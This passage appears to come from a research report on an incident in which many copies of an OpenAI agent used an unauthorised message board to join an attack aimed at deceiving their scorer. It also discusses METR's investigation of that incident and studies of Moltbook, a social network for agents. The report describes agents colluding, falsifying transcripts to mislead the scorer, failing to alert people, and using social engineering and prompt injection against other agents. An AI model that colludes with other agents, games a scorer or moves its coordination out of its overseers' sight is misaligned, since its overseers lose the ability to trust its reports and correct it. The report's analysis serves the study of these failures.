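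Conformity is harder to identify. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that the attack could work. Agents that joined then may have been copying the others, but they had also just learned that the attack was likely to succeed. We can't separate these influences in this incident, as the conformity experiments could. One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason for continuing, which is direct evidence of social influence, but it also mentioned its impossible task.

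A simulation could help tell the explanations apart by changing one condition at a time. Researchers could give the agents solvable tasks, hide how many others had joined, mix in models from other companies or provide a simple way to alert a person. They could not use the original research model, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and even its own researchers can no longer use it.

### Limits of the investigation

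OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions for the investigation. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It may well have been, because OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026 and broke further into the company's systems after 13 July.

The evidence also has limitations. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The agents falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to mislead the scorer. METR's AI analysts tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so they could have undercounted refusals and attempts to alert people.

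OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text, but that it stands by its conclusions.

### Why the attack does not test a mixed group

The attack is strong evidence that many copies of a model can recognise misconduct and still fail to stop it, but much weaker evidence about agents from rival companies. Both models known to have taken part came from OpenAI, and all or nearly all of the agents had the same kind of task and wanted to deceive the same imagined scorer. Proposals for rivalry between AI systems require agents that have the job of auditing the others or stand to gain by exposing them, and none of the agents in the attack fit that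 description.

A group of different models might have done better if one of them had been more willing to refuse or to call for help. But a different model given an impossible task would have had the same reason to join the others, so mixing models might not have helped. Even a model willing to report the others would have needed a way to reach someone at OpenAI.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

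Moltbook is probably closer to a mixed group, because anyone can connect an agent to it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-style platform that launched in January 2026 and allows only AI agents to join. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registrations by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

Far fewer agents may have been active. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents that wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Within three to five days, the agents developed forms of government, religions and tribal identities. This would fit the idea that models reproduce the ways people form groups, particularly on a site that resembles a human forum. But groups can have tribal identities without being in conflict, and the agents expressed favourable views of humans 21 times as often as hostile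 ones.

*Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Politics had the highest share of toxic content, at 36%, and economics had the highest share of malicious content, at 48%. This is compatible with the first result, since an agent can think well of humans and still insult other agents or try to cheat them.

Ten authors produced 20.5% of the harmful items, and *Form Without Function* concludes from this that a small group was responsible for much of the problem. But most of the harmful items came from other authors, and at least 23% of the content would still have been harmful without those ten. The figures measure only what agents wrote, not what they did.

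Attempts to manipulate other agents are closer to conflict than insults are. Zhang and colleagues found that social engineering (persuading a target to act against its own interests) made up 31.9% of attacks on the platform, while prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an agent will read) made up 3.7%. Adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones, but that engagement could include criticism and warnings as well as responses from agents that fell for the attack.

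Votes did not work well as a check. The ten authors with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The agents may have approved of the content, or they may rarely downvote anything. To tell which, researchers would have to compare these votes with those for harmless authors.

There is little evidence about how often agents on Moltbook agree. *Form Without Function* reports "agreement" rates, but these measure how often a comment matched the topic or toxicity level of the post above it, so two agents arguing about the same topic can count as agreeing. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments were shallow and only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal. With so little exchange, agents had few chances to settle disagreements or correct one another's mistakes.

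People may also be behind some of what looks like the agents' own behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a study by Li which concludes that people directed the platform's religions, talk of consciousness and hostility to humans. Both could be right, since an owner can tell an agent what to write without posting anything personally.

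If Li is right, a hostile post may show only that a model follows instructions. Researchers could examine this by comparing agents whose owners disclose their full instructions. Hostility from agents that weren't told to be hostile would be better evidence of inheritance, although they could still have picked it up from agents that were.
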